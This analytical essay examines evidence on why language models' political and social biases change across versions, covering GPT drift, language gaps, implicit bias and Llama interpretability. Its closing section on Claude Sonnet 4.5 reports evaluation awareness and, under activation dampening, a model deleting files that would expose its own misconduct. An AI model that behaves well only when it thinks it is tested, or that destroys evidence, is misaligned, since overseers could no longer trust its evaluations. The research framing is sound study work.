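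The published article adds a second task that makes a single filtering effect even less plausible. Walker and Timoneda took 377 tweets by members of the US Congress on economics or health, translated them into Polish and Swedish, and asked the models to place each one on a scale from extreme right to extreme left. GPT-4 gave fewer left-leaning labels than GPT-3.5. On economics, the reported probability of such a label fell from 0.588 to 0.413 in Polish and from 0.796 to 0.689 in Swedish. Walker and Timoneda suggest that the filters push answers in a liberal direction only on sensitive subjects such as abortion. That may be right, but if filtering can push answers left, push them right or leave them unchanged depending on the task, the explanation is consistent with a shift in either direction.

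These labels also may not measure the model's own politics. A conservative reader may place a tweet further to the left than a liberal reader would, so more left-leaning labels could indicate a more conservative model.

### Drift across dated versions

Other studies have compared more versions of GPT, and most find movement to the right. *Turning right?* (2025), by researchers at Peking University and Renmin University, used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. According to Euronews (2025), the researchers put its 62 questions to several GPT models more than 3,000 times each. The answers stayed on the libertarian left, but Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* describes a significant rightward shift in newer versions of both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

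Comparing two versions of GPT-4 tests the effect of post-training better than comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, because the two versions probably differ in fewer other ways. But outsiders can't confirm that pretraining stayed the same.

In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) pinned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to dated identifiers and collected 4,000 answers. The newer models appeared less left-leaning, although they still imitated progressive personality profiles. The paper's framework measures the size of drift and tests it statistically, but has no step for assigning a cause.

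*Changing Tunes* comes closer to narrowing down the causes. It tracks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 36 weeks, using 200 questions on 12 political topics each week. The answers moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. This timing makes training, or something else that changes with a release, a more likely cause than gradual changes in traffic or servers. But the models also hedged more over time, and a left-of-centre model that hedges more will score further right even if it has picked up no conservative views.

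The results also depend on the measure. *Only a Little to the Left* places GPT-4 near the centre and GPT-3.5 Turbo further from it, but also finds that the Political Compass Test exaggerates GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias compared with a better-designed survey. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistently models handle contrasting political prompts and shows no steady trend across OpenAI's models. GPT-4 scores 40.8 per cent, GPT-5 64.7, GPT-5.2 43.0 and GPT-5.5 57.2. If OpenAI had tightened one political filter year after year, the scores would probably have changed more smoothly.

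Some comparisons can no longer be repeated. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares conversations about abortion collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 to the same conversations with Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so nobody can use it to test a new explanation of the difference.

### Does a language gap reveal training data?

Walker and Timoneda's first conclusion is stronger than their second. Suppose an output filter replaces the same share f of non-liberal answers with liberal ones in every language. The probability p of a liberal answer then becomes p + f(1 − p), and the gap between two languages is multiplied by 1 − f, so the filter can shrink a gap but cannot create one. Setting f to 0.133 reproduces the Polish shift in the counts and gives a predicted probability of 0.388 for Swedish. The observed figure is 0.426, and the difference is small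 enough to be chance. For English, the predicted probability is 0.357 and the observed figure is 0.896, so a filter with the same strength in every language fits the English result badly.

Something before the filter must therefore differ between Polish and Swedish. Training text is the natural candidate, especially since Walker and Timoneda predicted the direction of the gap for two unrelated subjects. They acknowledge assuming that a model's average answer reflects the majority position in its training data. Continued pretraining can change a model's political answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) summarises experiments by Waight and colleagues in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

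But post-training can also differ by language, and so can the prompts. The Polish sentence about abortion is in the past tense, while the English and Swedish ones are in the present, and the Swedish one ends with an extra pronoun. In the tweet task, the Polish prompt lists the right-wing labels first, while the Swedish prompt starts with the left-wing ones. If the models tended to choose labels near the start of the list, that alone would make the Swedish results look more left-leaning. Testing several wordings per language, with the labels in random order, would have removed much of this doubt.

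Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison across languages to newer models. He asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. He scored each language from −100 to 100 by subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The score was −70.49 in Ukrainian and −44.97 in Russian, so answers in both languages favoured Ukraine, but more strongly in Ukrainian. When he matched languages to countries, a more Russia-leaning score went with more favourable public opinion of Russia in 35 countries (a correlation of 0.569) and with less aid to Ukraine among 41 donors (−0.707).

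All three models showed the broad pattern, which is easier to explain by texts that several companies use than by one company's filter. For some languages, though, the model may simply understand the language poorly and give middling ratings to everything. That would produce a balance near zero, which looks Russia-leaning on this scale. Sango, spoken mainly in the Central African Republic, was closest to zero, at −27.31. Chupilkin did not trace any narrative through training data and says that doing so would require examining the texts and changing them.

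Other newer results show that a language gap can almost disappear. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to decide Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes, but a Mistral model did so on only 50 per cent. Models can therefore differ greatly in how much their answers depend on the language. The study is a weak test of whether a model reflects Swiss regional opinion, because most German, French and Italian text comes from outside Switzerland. The Mistral model also refused 42 per cent of the questions in Romansh, so even refusals, which developers usually instil in post-training, may depend on the language.

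*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when asked about Taiwan's sovereignty, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model was more biased towards Beijing's position in English than in Chinese. Text from China should, if anything, make the Chinese answers more biased. The paper gives deliberate training for foreign audiences as one possible explanation but calls it speculative. By Walker and Timoneda's rule, we would attribute the difference to English training texts, but DeepSeek may have introduced it at a later stage, deliberately or not.

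## Biased completions that disappeared: awareness of bias or a changed representation?

Walker and Timoneda found some evidence about where a bias came from by comparing languages. A bias that disappears from a model's answers raises a different problem, because it may still be present inside the model. In an early, well-documented case, violent completions about Muslims were common in GPT-3, rare in a retrained version of it, and more common again in ChatGPT.

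### Violent completions in three GPT models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict text but not on human preferences. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports that 66 of its 100 completions of the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" were violent. For Christians the figure was 13 to 15 per cent. GPT-3 also completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" or a related word 23 per cent of the time.

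They counted a completion as violent if it contained any item on a list of words and word fragments, such as "kill", "bomb" and "shot". This measure is crude, since a completion they print in which two men order two shots of vodka in a bar would count as violent. But they used the same list for every religion, so the measure's crudeness can't explain a gap as large as the one between 66 and 15.

Abid and colleagues also lowered the rate of violent completions without changing the model. Starting the prompt with "Muslims are hard-working" cut the rate to about 20 per cent, while using "calm" instead had no significant effect. The most effective adjectives seemed to move the story to another subject, such as money. A new system prompt could therefore produce the same kind of decline as retraining.

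OpenAI retrained GPT-3 using human ratings of its answers, partly to reduce toxic output. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the test on the new version, InstructGPT. They also replaced the religious label with made-up names typical of each religion ("Ayman Elamin walked into a") and with the names of American celebrities.

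| Prompt | Muslim | Christian | Hindu | Prompts per religion, if split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the religion | 5 violent | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Made-up common names | 18 | 8 | 4 | 160 |
| Celebrity names | 9 | 1 | 4 | 160 |

With the religious label, the rate for Muslims was about 2.5 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 66 per cent, because Hemmatian and Varshney counted only completions in which the person in the prompt committed a crime. In 27 per cent of their violent completions someone else was the perpetrator, and in 16 per cent it was unclear whether the act was criminal. If the same shares applied to GPT-3 and did not overlap, the stricter measure would lower its 66 per cent to about 38, still far above 2.5.

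The increase with names is harder to interpret. The rate rose to about 11 per cent for Muslims, but it also rose for Christians, from zero to 5 per cent. "A Muslim walked into a" sounds like the start of a joke, while a full name followed by "walked into a" sounds like a crime report in a local newspaper. Some of the increase probably comes from this change of genre. Hemmatian and Varshney also did not give the named prompts to the original GPT-3, so nobody can tell how much retraining lowered the rate for those prompts.

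The content of the stories is better evidence that the stereotype survived. Armed robbery appeared about equally often for all three religions, but bombs and terrorism appeared only in stories about Muslims. The model could also be biased despite its low numbers with the religious label. OpenAI had reported that retraining made the model much less toxic but barely changed its scores on general tests of bias, and a model that rarely writes about violence can show only a small difference between groups, even if it is biased.

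The decline did not last. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) ran larger versions of the experiment and added ChatGPT. When the prompt contained the word "Muslim", ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than GPT-3's. When the prompt used names, ChatGPT and InstructGPT produced violent completions at about the same rate, according to the results section, although the abstract describes ChatGPT's bias as much stronger with either kind of prompt. They conclude that further development had undone much of the earlier debiasing. That is possible, but ChatGPT also had a different interface and other further training, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

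Results also depend on the task. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) adapted the comparison to loan applications and found small differences in GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of which favoured Muslim applicants. The paper suggests that the model may have had fairness training for financial decisions, but a link between Muslims and violence might also have little bearing on a loan decision.

### Explicit and implicit bias

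Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their opinion, from implicit bias, which shows up in indirect tasks. The usual measure of implicit bias in people, the Implicit Association Test, records how quickly they sort words into pairs of categories. Hemmatian and Varshney's prompts similarly used names to bring up religion indirectly. For language models, "implicit" describes the kind of test and doesn't imply that the model has an unconscious mind.

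Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the test into a written task. They gave a model a list of words and had it write one of two group labels, such as "black" or "white", after each. Suppose a and b are the labels, X is the set of words that a stereotype links to a, and Y is the set it links to b. If N(a, X) is the number of words from X that the model pairs with a, the score is

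bias = N(a, X)/[N(a, X) + N(a, Y)] + N(b, Y)/[N(b, X) + N(b, Y)] − 1.

The score is 1 if every pair fits the stereotype, 0 if the pairs are balanced and −1 if every pair goes against it. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive words to "white", a score of 1. On a standard set of direct questions about social groups, the same model correctly answered 98 per cent of the time that it did not have enough information. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including two from Anthropic, and found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

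Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two job candidates should apply for a secretarial post and which for an executive one. The models refused about a fifth of these tasks, while GPT-4 completed word lists for every stereotype. In GPT-4, each additional point on the word test multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so the word list may have influenced the decision that followed.

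Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used an even less direct cue. They showed models tweets in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") or the same content in standard American English, and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer. The prompts never mentioned race, but the adjectives that models linked to the dialect most closely resembled the stereotypes that Americans reported in the 1930s.

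Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is close to a before-and-after test. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models gave when asked directly about African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05, while the adjectives linked to African American English moved only from −1.15 to −1.03. They attribute the contrast to human feedback, which they say improved overt answers but not covert ones. However, they compared only nine prompts, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the change in the dialect score runs from −0.3 to 0.55, so a moderate improvement is possible. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback, as may the GPT versions that Walker and Timoneda compared.

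Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about overt racism and train against it, but that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess about OpenAI's own feedback data, which the company has not published. Bai and colleagues likewise say they can only offer hypotheses about mechanisms in closed models.

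### Four explanations for a clean answer

Suppose an old version of a model gave biased answers to direct questions about a group and a new version does not. At least four explanations are possible.

Under *suppression*, the model still has the stereotype, but it detects that the prompt concerns a sensitive topic and gives a different answer. This is awareness only in a functional sense, and it differs from detecting that a prompt is a test, the possibility that arises with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under *weakening*, training has reduced the association itself. Under *blindness*, the model no longer represents the topic when a prompt is ambiguous, so its training on how to treat that topic does not affect its answers to those prompts. Finally, an *output filter* may block or replace biased answers from an unchanged model.

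| Explanation | Direct prompts | Indirect prompts | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Clean | Biased when the cue is too subtle to trigger suppression | Topic and stereotype both present; removing the signal of sensitivity brings biased answers back |
| Weakening | Clean | Clean, or much less biased | Stereotype weak in every context; removing the signal of sensitivity changes little |
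| Blindness | Clean, because the topic is obvious | Biased when the wording is ambiguous, clean when the cue is clear | Topic weak in ambiguous prompts; adding it reduces the bias |
| Output filter | Blocked, or replaced with a fixed sentence | Biased when the text does not match the filter's criteria | Same as in the old version; the model still writes the biased answer |

These explanations can be true together. The blindness explanation even depends on a form of suppression, because it works only if a model that represents the topic avoids the biased answer.

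For InstructGPT, an output filter is the least convincing of the four explanations. A filter that checks completions for violence should catch a bombing story whether the prompt contained "Muslim" or "Ayman Elamin". To produce the observed difference, it would have to check for the religious label and the violence together. But moderation software can miss most implicit bias. When Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's word lists through a moderation tool, it flagged 3 per cent of those on race, 17 per cent of those on Islam, and none for most other stereotypes. So in a different model, a filter might well block overt statements and let implicit ones through.

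Hemmatian and Varshney also have evidence that the model was not blind to religion. They trained a simple classifier to guess the religion in the prompt from a numerical summary of the completion. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.85 to 0.87 with religious labels and 0.79 to 0.85 with common names. The model clearly adapted its stories to the prompt. But the classifier may have picked up names that the completions repeated, or places associated with those names, so the high score does not prove that the model represented religion itself.

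That leaves suppression and weakening, and both probably contributed. Weakening alone would not explain why the remaining violent completions followed such specific stereotypes. Suppression tied to the word "Muslim" would explain why names led to more violent completions, but the change of genre would also partly explain this.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should shift belief between explanations. If E is the result and H is an explanation, then

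P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H) is the probability of the explanation before the result and P(E | H) is the probability of the result if the explanation is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the result, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an auditor has ruled out an output filter on a closed model. The auditor gives suppression, weakening and blindness a starting probability of one third each.

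The auditor first asks a direct question about the group and gets an answer that shows no bias. If this result has a probability of 0.9 under all three explanations, the probability of each explanation stays at one third. Even a thousand more such answers to direct questions would not change these probabilities, because the answers are equally likely under all three explanations.

The auditor then tries an indirect prompt and gets a biased answer.

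| Explanation | Starting probability | Probability of a biased indirect answer | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.47 |
| Weakening | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.12 |
| Blindness | 0.333 | 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.41 |

Weakening has become much less likely, but suppression and blindness are almost equally likely. Their ratio is 0.8 to 0.7, and each further biased answer would multiply it by only 1.14. If the answers were independent, the auditor would need 18 of them to make suppression ten times as likely as blindness. Repeated answers from one model to similar prompts are not independent. The conclusion would also depend on a small difference between the auditor's estimates of two probabilities.

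A measurement inside the model could distinguish the three explanations much better. Suppose the auditor checks whether the model represents the group when it reads the indirect prompt, and finds almost no sign that it does. If that finding has a probability of 0.1 under suppression, 0.3 under weakening and 0.8 under blindness, then the probabilities of the three explanations become 0.11, 0.09 and 0.80. Nobody outside the company can make this measurement in a closed model, but researchers have tried it in an open one.

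### *Aligned but Blind*: the same question inside Llama 3

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama 3 models both before and after post-training. According to Meta, the two versions of each model share the same pretraining, so any difference between the base version and the post-trained, or aligned, version must come from post-training. Outsiders can't make this comparison for GPT-4. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao, Hofmann and Bai, 2025) used it on Llama 3 to study associations with the words "black" and "white".

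Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts. An implicit prompt might list "walkman" and "grenade" and ask the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each label once. The matching explicit prompt states a pairing and asks whether the model agrees with it. Other prompts used words for guilt and innocence, or pleasant and unpleasant adjectives. They kept the two prompts in each pair similar in length, wording and answer format.

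The unbiased score differs between the two kinds of prompt. A model that rejects every stereotype scores 0 per cent on the explicit prompts. On the implicit prompts it has to assign the labels somehow, so an unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word 50 per cent of the time. The results for the version with 70 billion weights were:

| Prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased score |
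|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, "black" and "white" | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Implicit, with an instruction to treat the words purely as colours | | 93.6% | 50% |
| Implicit, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | | 38.5% | 50% |

Post-training almost eliminated explicit bias and greatly increased implicit bias. The last two rows suggest why. The aligned model answered the ambiguous prompts almost exactly as it did when told that the words were colours. When names made race clear, its bias reversed slightly, and it gave the negative word to the Black name less than half the time. The scoring may exaggerate this reversal because it counts any other answer, including a refusal, as unbiased.

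The colour result also makes it less clear what the 91.4 per cent measures. If the model reads "black" as a colour, then pairing it with "revolver" or "tragic" may reflect the usual colour of guns or the colour of mourning rather than a racial stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which simple models of which words occur together, trained on ordinary text, reproduced human results on the Implicit Association Test. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. This makes sense for judging harm to users, but it leaves open whether post-training strengthened a racial stereotype or a colour association.

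Alternatively, the base model may simply have been bad at the task. Base models often continue a question instead of answering it, and random answers give a score near 50 per cent. If the base model had the same 91.4 per cent tendency as the aligned one but showed it in only about a third of the prompts and guessed in the rest, it would score 64.1 per cent. Post-training could then have made an existing association visible just by teaching the model to follow instructions. The explicit score of 49.6 per cent could also be partly due to guessing.

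#### Activation patching

To find out how the model represented the words, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, the copying of activity from one run into another that Ciaperoni and colleagues had applied to medical advice. Here the aim was to read the meaning of the copied activity. The procedure, carried out on the smaller models with 8 billion weights, had five steps:

1. Run an implicit prompt and save the activity at the word "black" or "white" in one layer.
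2. Ask the model separately whether the word "something" refers to race or color, and record the probability of each answer. (They chose "something" because it left the model most evenly split.)
3. Ask again, but replace the activity at "something" with the saved activity.
4. Record how much the probabilities of "race" and "color" have changed.
5. Repeat this for every layer and average the changes.

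The race-blind score is the average change for "color" minus the average change for "race":

r = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race).

If the saved activity raises the probability of "color" by 10 percentage points and lowers that of "race" by 8.8, the score is 0.188. A positive score means the activity reads more like a colour than a race, and a negative score means the opposite.

| Model and kind of prompt | "Black" and "white" | "Black" and "white" as colours | Names |
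|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | −0.345 |
| Base, implicit | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.038 |
| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.334 |
| Base, explicit | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.042 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words scored almost the same as words explicitly described as colours, and their scores followed nearly the same pattern across layers (correlation 0.944). Names, however, produced a strong reading of race. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model can represent race but does not when the words are ambiguous. They suggest that its safety training therefore has no effect on those prompts.

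The evidence about the aligned model is fairly good, but the comparison with the base model is weaker. Sun and colleagues take the base model's near-zero scores to mean that it represents race and colour about equally. But its score for names such as DeShawn (−0.038) is almost the same as its score for words that the prompt calls colours (−0.022), and a working test should separate the two easily. The base model may have been poor at answering the question about race and colour. If so, its scores are weak evidence of what it represented and don't clearly show what post-training changed.

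Sun and colleagues' second method does not limit the answer to two words. They insert the saved activity into a prompt that asks the model to describe it, then count the descriptions related to race. On implicit prompts, the average was 96 for the base model and 25 for the aligned one. This supports a real change, and here the base model did more than guess. But the aligned model wrote its own descriptions. If post-training had taught it to avoid talking about race, it would produce fewer such descriptions even if the activity had not changed. The aligned model's count was also much lower on explicit prompts (52 against 130), where the topic was obvious.

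#### Adding race back

If the model is biased because it doesn't represent race, making it represent race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues saved the activity for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted it when the aligned 8-billion-parameter model read the same words in implicit prompts. This method, called steering, reduced the share of biased answers from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, a little over half of the way to 50. The link between "black" and weapons fell the most, from 90 to 57.5 per cent. Inserting the activity in early layers worked best, and after layer 18 it had little or no effect.

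This is the strongest evidence for blindness, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. However, replacing a word's activity in the early layers may disrupt the model whatever the new activity contains, and that disruption would also move its answers towards 50 per cent. Inserting activity from a phrase about colours, or about something unrelated, would test this, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a control.

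They also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race, and biased answers to the implicit prompts fell to 42.4 per cent. Besides supplying the missing topic, this training exposed the model to the kind of statement people make when they object to racism, because some of the example answers described unequal treatment at work. Fine-tuning the late layers, or all of them, also raised the rate at which the model failed to give a clear answer from 0.7 to about 17 per cent on one set of tests.

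#### Two sizes of model

The main behavioural results come from the model with 70 billion weights, while the patching and steering results come from the one with 8 billion. The two behaved differently: the smaller aligned model agreed with 61.1 per cent of the biased explicit statements, compared with 8.1 per cent for the larger one. The model that Sun and colleagues steered was therefore biased on both kinds of prompt, and did not show the contrast that needed explaining, between unbiased direct answers and biased indirect ones.

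Steering still shows that the representation of race can influence implicit answers in a Llama model, but not that blindness to race produced the contrast in the larger one. Comparing the base and aligned models also doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible, since Meta used both example answers and preference training.

### From Llama back to GPT

Sun and colleagues made no measurements in a GPT model, so Llama can only serve as a stand-in, with the same limits as the open-model studies of ChatGPT's use of "delve". Outsiders can still check whether GPT models behave the same way.

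GPT-4's results look similar but are harder to interpret. In the main runs reported in their supplement, Bai and colleagues found a score of 0.998 with the words "black" and "white" and almost exactly zero with names, as blindness predicts. However, the names included surnames such as Johnson and Miller, which are weak signals of race, so the model may have scored zero only because it had no cue. The scores with names were also unstable. The same test gave 0.321 in an earlier pilot. For Arab and Muslim names, GPT-4 scored 0.56 in the pilot and −1 in the main run, then 0.21 and 0.12 when Bai and colleagues reworded the instructions.

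Blindness explains the violent completions less well. Names are a clearer cue to religion than "black" is to race, so if blindness were the cause, names should lead to less biased answers. They did in Llama, but in InstructGPT they led to more violence. Blindness also doesn't explain implicit bias about words with only one plausible meaning, such as "transgender". *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used Bai and colleagues' method and found that models which showed no bias when asked directly still mostly paired negative words with "transgender". This result would fit better with the idea that direct questions trigger suppression and word lists don't.

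Evidence supports blindness as an explanation for "black" and "white" in Llama, but it probably doesn't explain in general why unbiased direct answers and biased indirect ones occur together. The explanation may differ between groups, even within one model.

An outsider could also test GPT-4 by adding a clause to the word list saying that "black" and "white" refer to people. If the bias remained, that would be evidence against both suppression and blindness. If it disappeared, the result would fit both explanations, because the clause could supply a missing representation of race or make an existing one prominent enough to trigger suppression. Telling them apart would require examining how GPT-4 represents "black" before the clause is added, and only OpenAI has the access to do that.

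## Claude Sonnet 4.5: better conduct or awareness of being tested?

Developers can look inside their own closed models, and in September 2025 Anthropic published what it had found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* called it Anthropic's "most aligned frontier model yet", meaning that it acted as intended more reliably than its predecessors, and credited improved capabilities and extensive safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes the tests it ran before release, reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less in tests than earlier Claude models, but also remarked much more often that it seemed to be being tested.

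Training may have improved the model's dispositions, so that it behaves better everywhere. Or the model may behave better only when it recognises that it is being tested, and otherwise act much like its predecessor. The test scores would be the same in either case, so an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell which explanation is right.

### Less misconduct, more remarks

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated audit. Other Claude models acted out variants of about 400 scenarios, many of them designed to draw Sonnet 4.5 into misconduct, and a Claude model scored the transcripts. Sonnet 4.5's overall misconduct score was less than half that of Sonnet 4, the best earlier model. In a separate set of scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage or fraud, earlier Claude models had consistently acted unethically, while Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in 2 of about 52,000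 runs.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research (a nonprofit that tests models for deception) also counted how often the model voiced awareness of being tested. The two outside groups used checkpoints from shortly before release.

| Who counted | What they counted | Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusals or remarks about a suspicious setting | about 13% | |
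| UK AI Security Institute | Unprompted remarks about being in a test | 16.6% | 3.5% (Sonnet 4), 1.6% (Opus 4.1) |
| Apollo Research | Unambiguous references to a test | 58% | 22% (Opus 4.1) |

The rates depend heavily on the scenarios, so only comparisons within a row mean much. They also measure what the model writes, which may not match what it can detect. When the UK institute asked the model directly whether a setting was a test or real use, it answered about as accurately as earlier models. Anthropic thinks that the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that training made this recognition more prominent.

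Anthropic found that models that remark on being tested rarely go on to do anything harmful, and Apollo could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the low deception rates it measured. But the link between these remarks and good conduct is only a correlation. A model that examines a strange situation more carefully might both comment on it and refuse, without either causing the other. Excluding every transcript with a remark would not settle the question either, because the model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

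Anthropic tried to make the audit more realistic by screening out obviously implausible messages before they reached the model. Awareness of being tested fell by about 25 per cent and misconduct rose by about 5 per cent. A rise is what we would expect if the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, but the rise was small, and the screening removed only the most obvious signs of a test.

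Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, used only the published results to argue against awareness as the main explanation. The model's conduct also improved in parts of the evaluation where it had too little context to know it was being tested, because identical situations could easily arise in ordinary use. This is a good argument for those situations, but it is weaker for the extreme scenarios, where both the misconduct and the remarks were concentrated.

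### Looking inside the model

Anthropic compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity in one layer into many features, each responding to a fairly narrow kind of text. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. On several sets of misconduct tests, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most during post-training.

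For one of these sets, the "honeypots" (invented situations that offer the model a chance to misbehave), Anthropic measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the growth there can't have come from the model's own remarks. The growth was also fairly specific, since activity on ordinary pretraining documents barely changed, and the features that grew on everyday chat questions mostly concerned formatting. But two features linked to misbehaving AI characters had weakened, which is evidence for a real improvement in dispositions.

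A further comparison exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. If z is the score a model gives to a candidate for the next token, the exaggerated score is

z(new) + α[z(new) − z(old)].

At α = 0 the text comes from the new model, at α = −1 it comes from the old one, and at α = 1 the difference between them counts twice. At α = 1 the remarks about testing became more common and tended to come earlier, and in some scenarios they appeared where Sonnet 4.5 itself had made none. Anthropic took this as a hint that the model is aware of being tested without saying so, but the method could also just be exaggerating a learned habit of speech.

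Anthropic dampened the model's awareness of being tested to see whether that awareness affected its conduct. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's internal activity that they thought might represent fiction, unreality or testing. Ten were features, and four were differences between the model's activity on contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They pushed the activity away from one direction at a time, at every token, and ran the tests again. Sun and colleagues also used steering on Llama, but they pushed the activity toward a direction instead of away from it.

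| Test | Voiced awareness, normal model | Misconduct, normal model | Highest misconduct with dampening | Misconduct, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

On the honeypots, dampening any of the 14 directions reduced the remarks, but dampening only some of them raised misconduct. As a control, Anthropic dampened ten randomly chosen features with the same strength. The remarks fell by less, and misconduct stayed at zero.

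### How much of the improvement does awareness explain?

Let m be a model's normal rate of misconduct and d its rate under dampening. The improvement from the old model to the new one then splits into two parts:

m(old) − m(new) = [m(old) − d(new)] + [d(new) − m(new)].

Dampening undoes 9 of the 11 points of improvement on the honeypots, so awareness might account for most of that improvement. On research sabotage, if "a few per cent" means 3 prompts out of 50, dampening undoes 6 points of an improvement of more than 40, leaving more than 34.

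Anthropic concluded that awareness accounts for "a portion, but not all" of the improvement, and stressed that misconduct never exceeded Sonnet 4's even with dampening. The evidence supports this well for research sabotage but much less well for the honeypots. The dampened model misbehaved in 9 of 100 honeypot cases, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 16 per cent. That range includes Sonnet 4's 11 per cent, so the test is too small to show that the dampened model still behaved better.

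The split is also incomplete, because Anthropic measured Sonnet 4 only without dampening. Sonnet 4 may have recognised some of the tests too. If dampening had raised its misconduct as well, awareness would explain less of the difference between the two models than the figure of 9 out of 11 suggests.

Dampening raised misconduct more in the early checkpoint than in the final model, sometimes pushing the rate on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic inferred that later training had improved conduct in ways that do not depend on awareness. This is plausible, but dampening nearly any of the directions completely removed remarks about being tested in the early checkpoint, while it only made them less common in the final model. The final model may have been harder to push into misconduct partly because dampening left more of its awareness intact.

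### Side effects and silent awareness

Altering a model's internal activity can damage the model. In one honeypot, the model learned that an inspection might expose its own misconduct and had a chance to delete the evidence. Normally it refused to delete the files, without mentioning a test. With one direction in its internal activity dampened, it deleted them without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even for misbehaving models. Anthropic suggested that the dampening had made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or had degraded its reasoning.

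Anthropic responded to this worry by excluding garbled transcripts and noting that dampening random features produced no misconduct. This control is useful but incomplete. The researchers matched its strength to the ten features, but not to the four prompt-based directions, one of which produced the file deletion. Random features may also have little to do with temptation or caution. A stronger control would dampen features that are equally active in these scenarios but unrelated to whether the scenarios are real.

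A direction may also represent more than testing. A feature for suspicious content could plausibly help a model spot fraudulent requests in ordinary use, and a model without it might be more gullible whether or not it was being tested. When Anthropic repeated the experiment in the automated audits, the added misconduct was mostly complying with harmful instructions and going along with leading scenarios, which greater gullibility would also produce. Anthropic replied that its contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and that the texts activating its features do not appear to concern ethics, but acknowledged that it could not definitively rule out a mixture.

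The measured effect may instead be too small, because the model may still be aware of a test after it stops remarking on one. Anthropic considered the file-deletion case suggestive evidence of such silent awareness, because the normal model had said nothing about a test and dampening still changed what it did. Anthropic also looked for the effect, without intervening, in 1,000 answers from the early checkpoint. Among the answers that contained no remark about a test, the features for fake and fictional content predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. Anthropic called the prediction quite weak, so these features explain little of why the model behaved well in some answers and badly in others.

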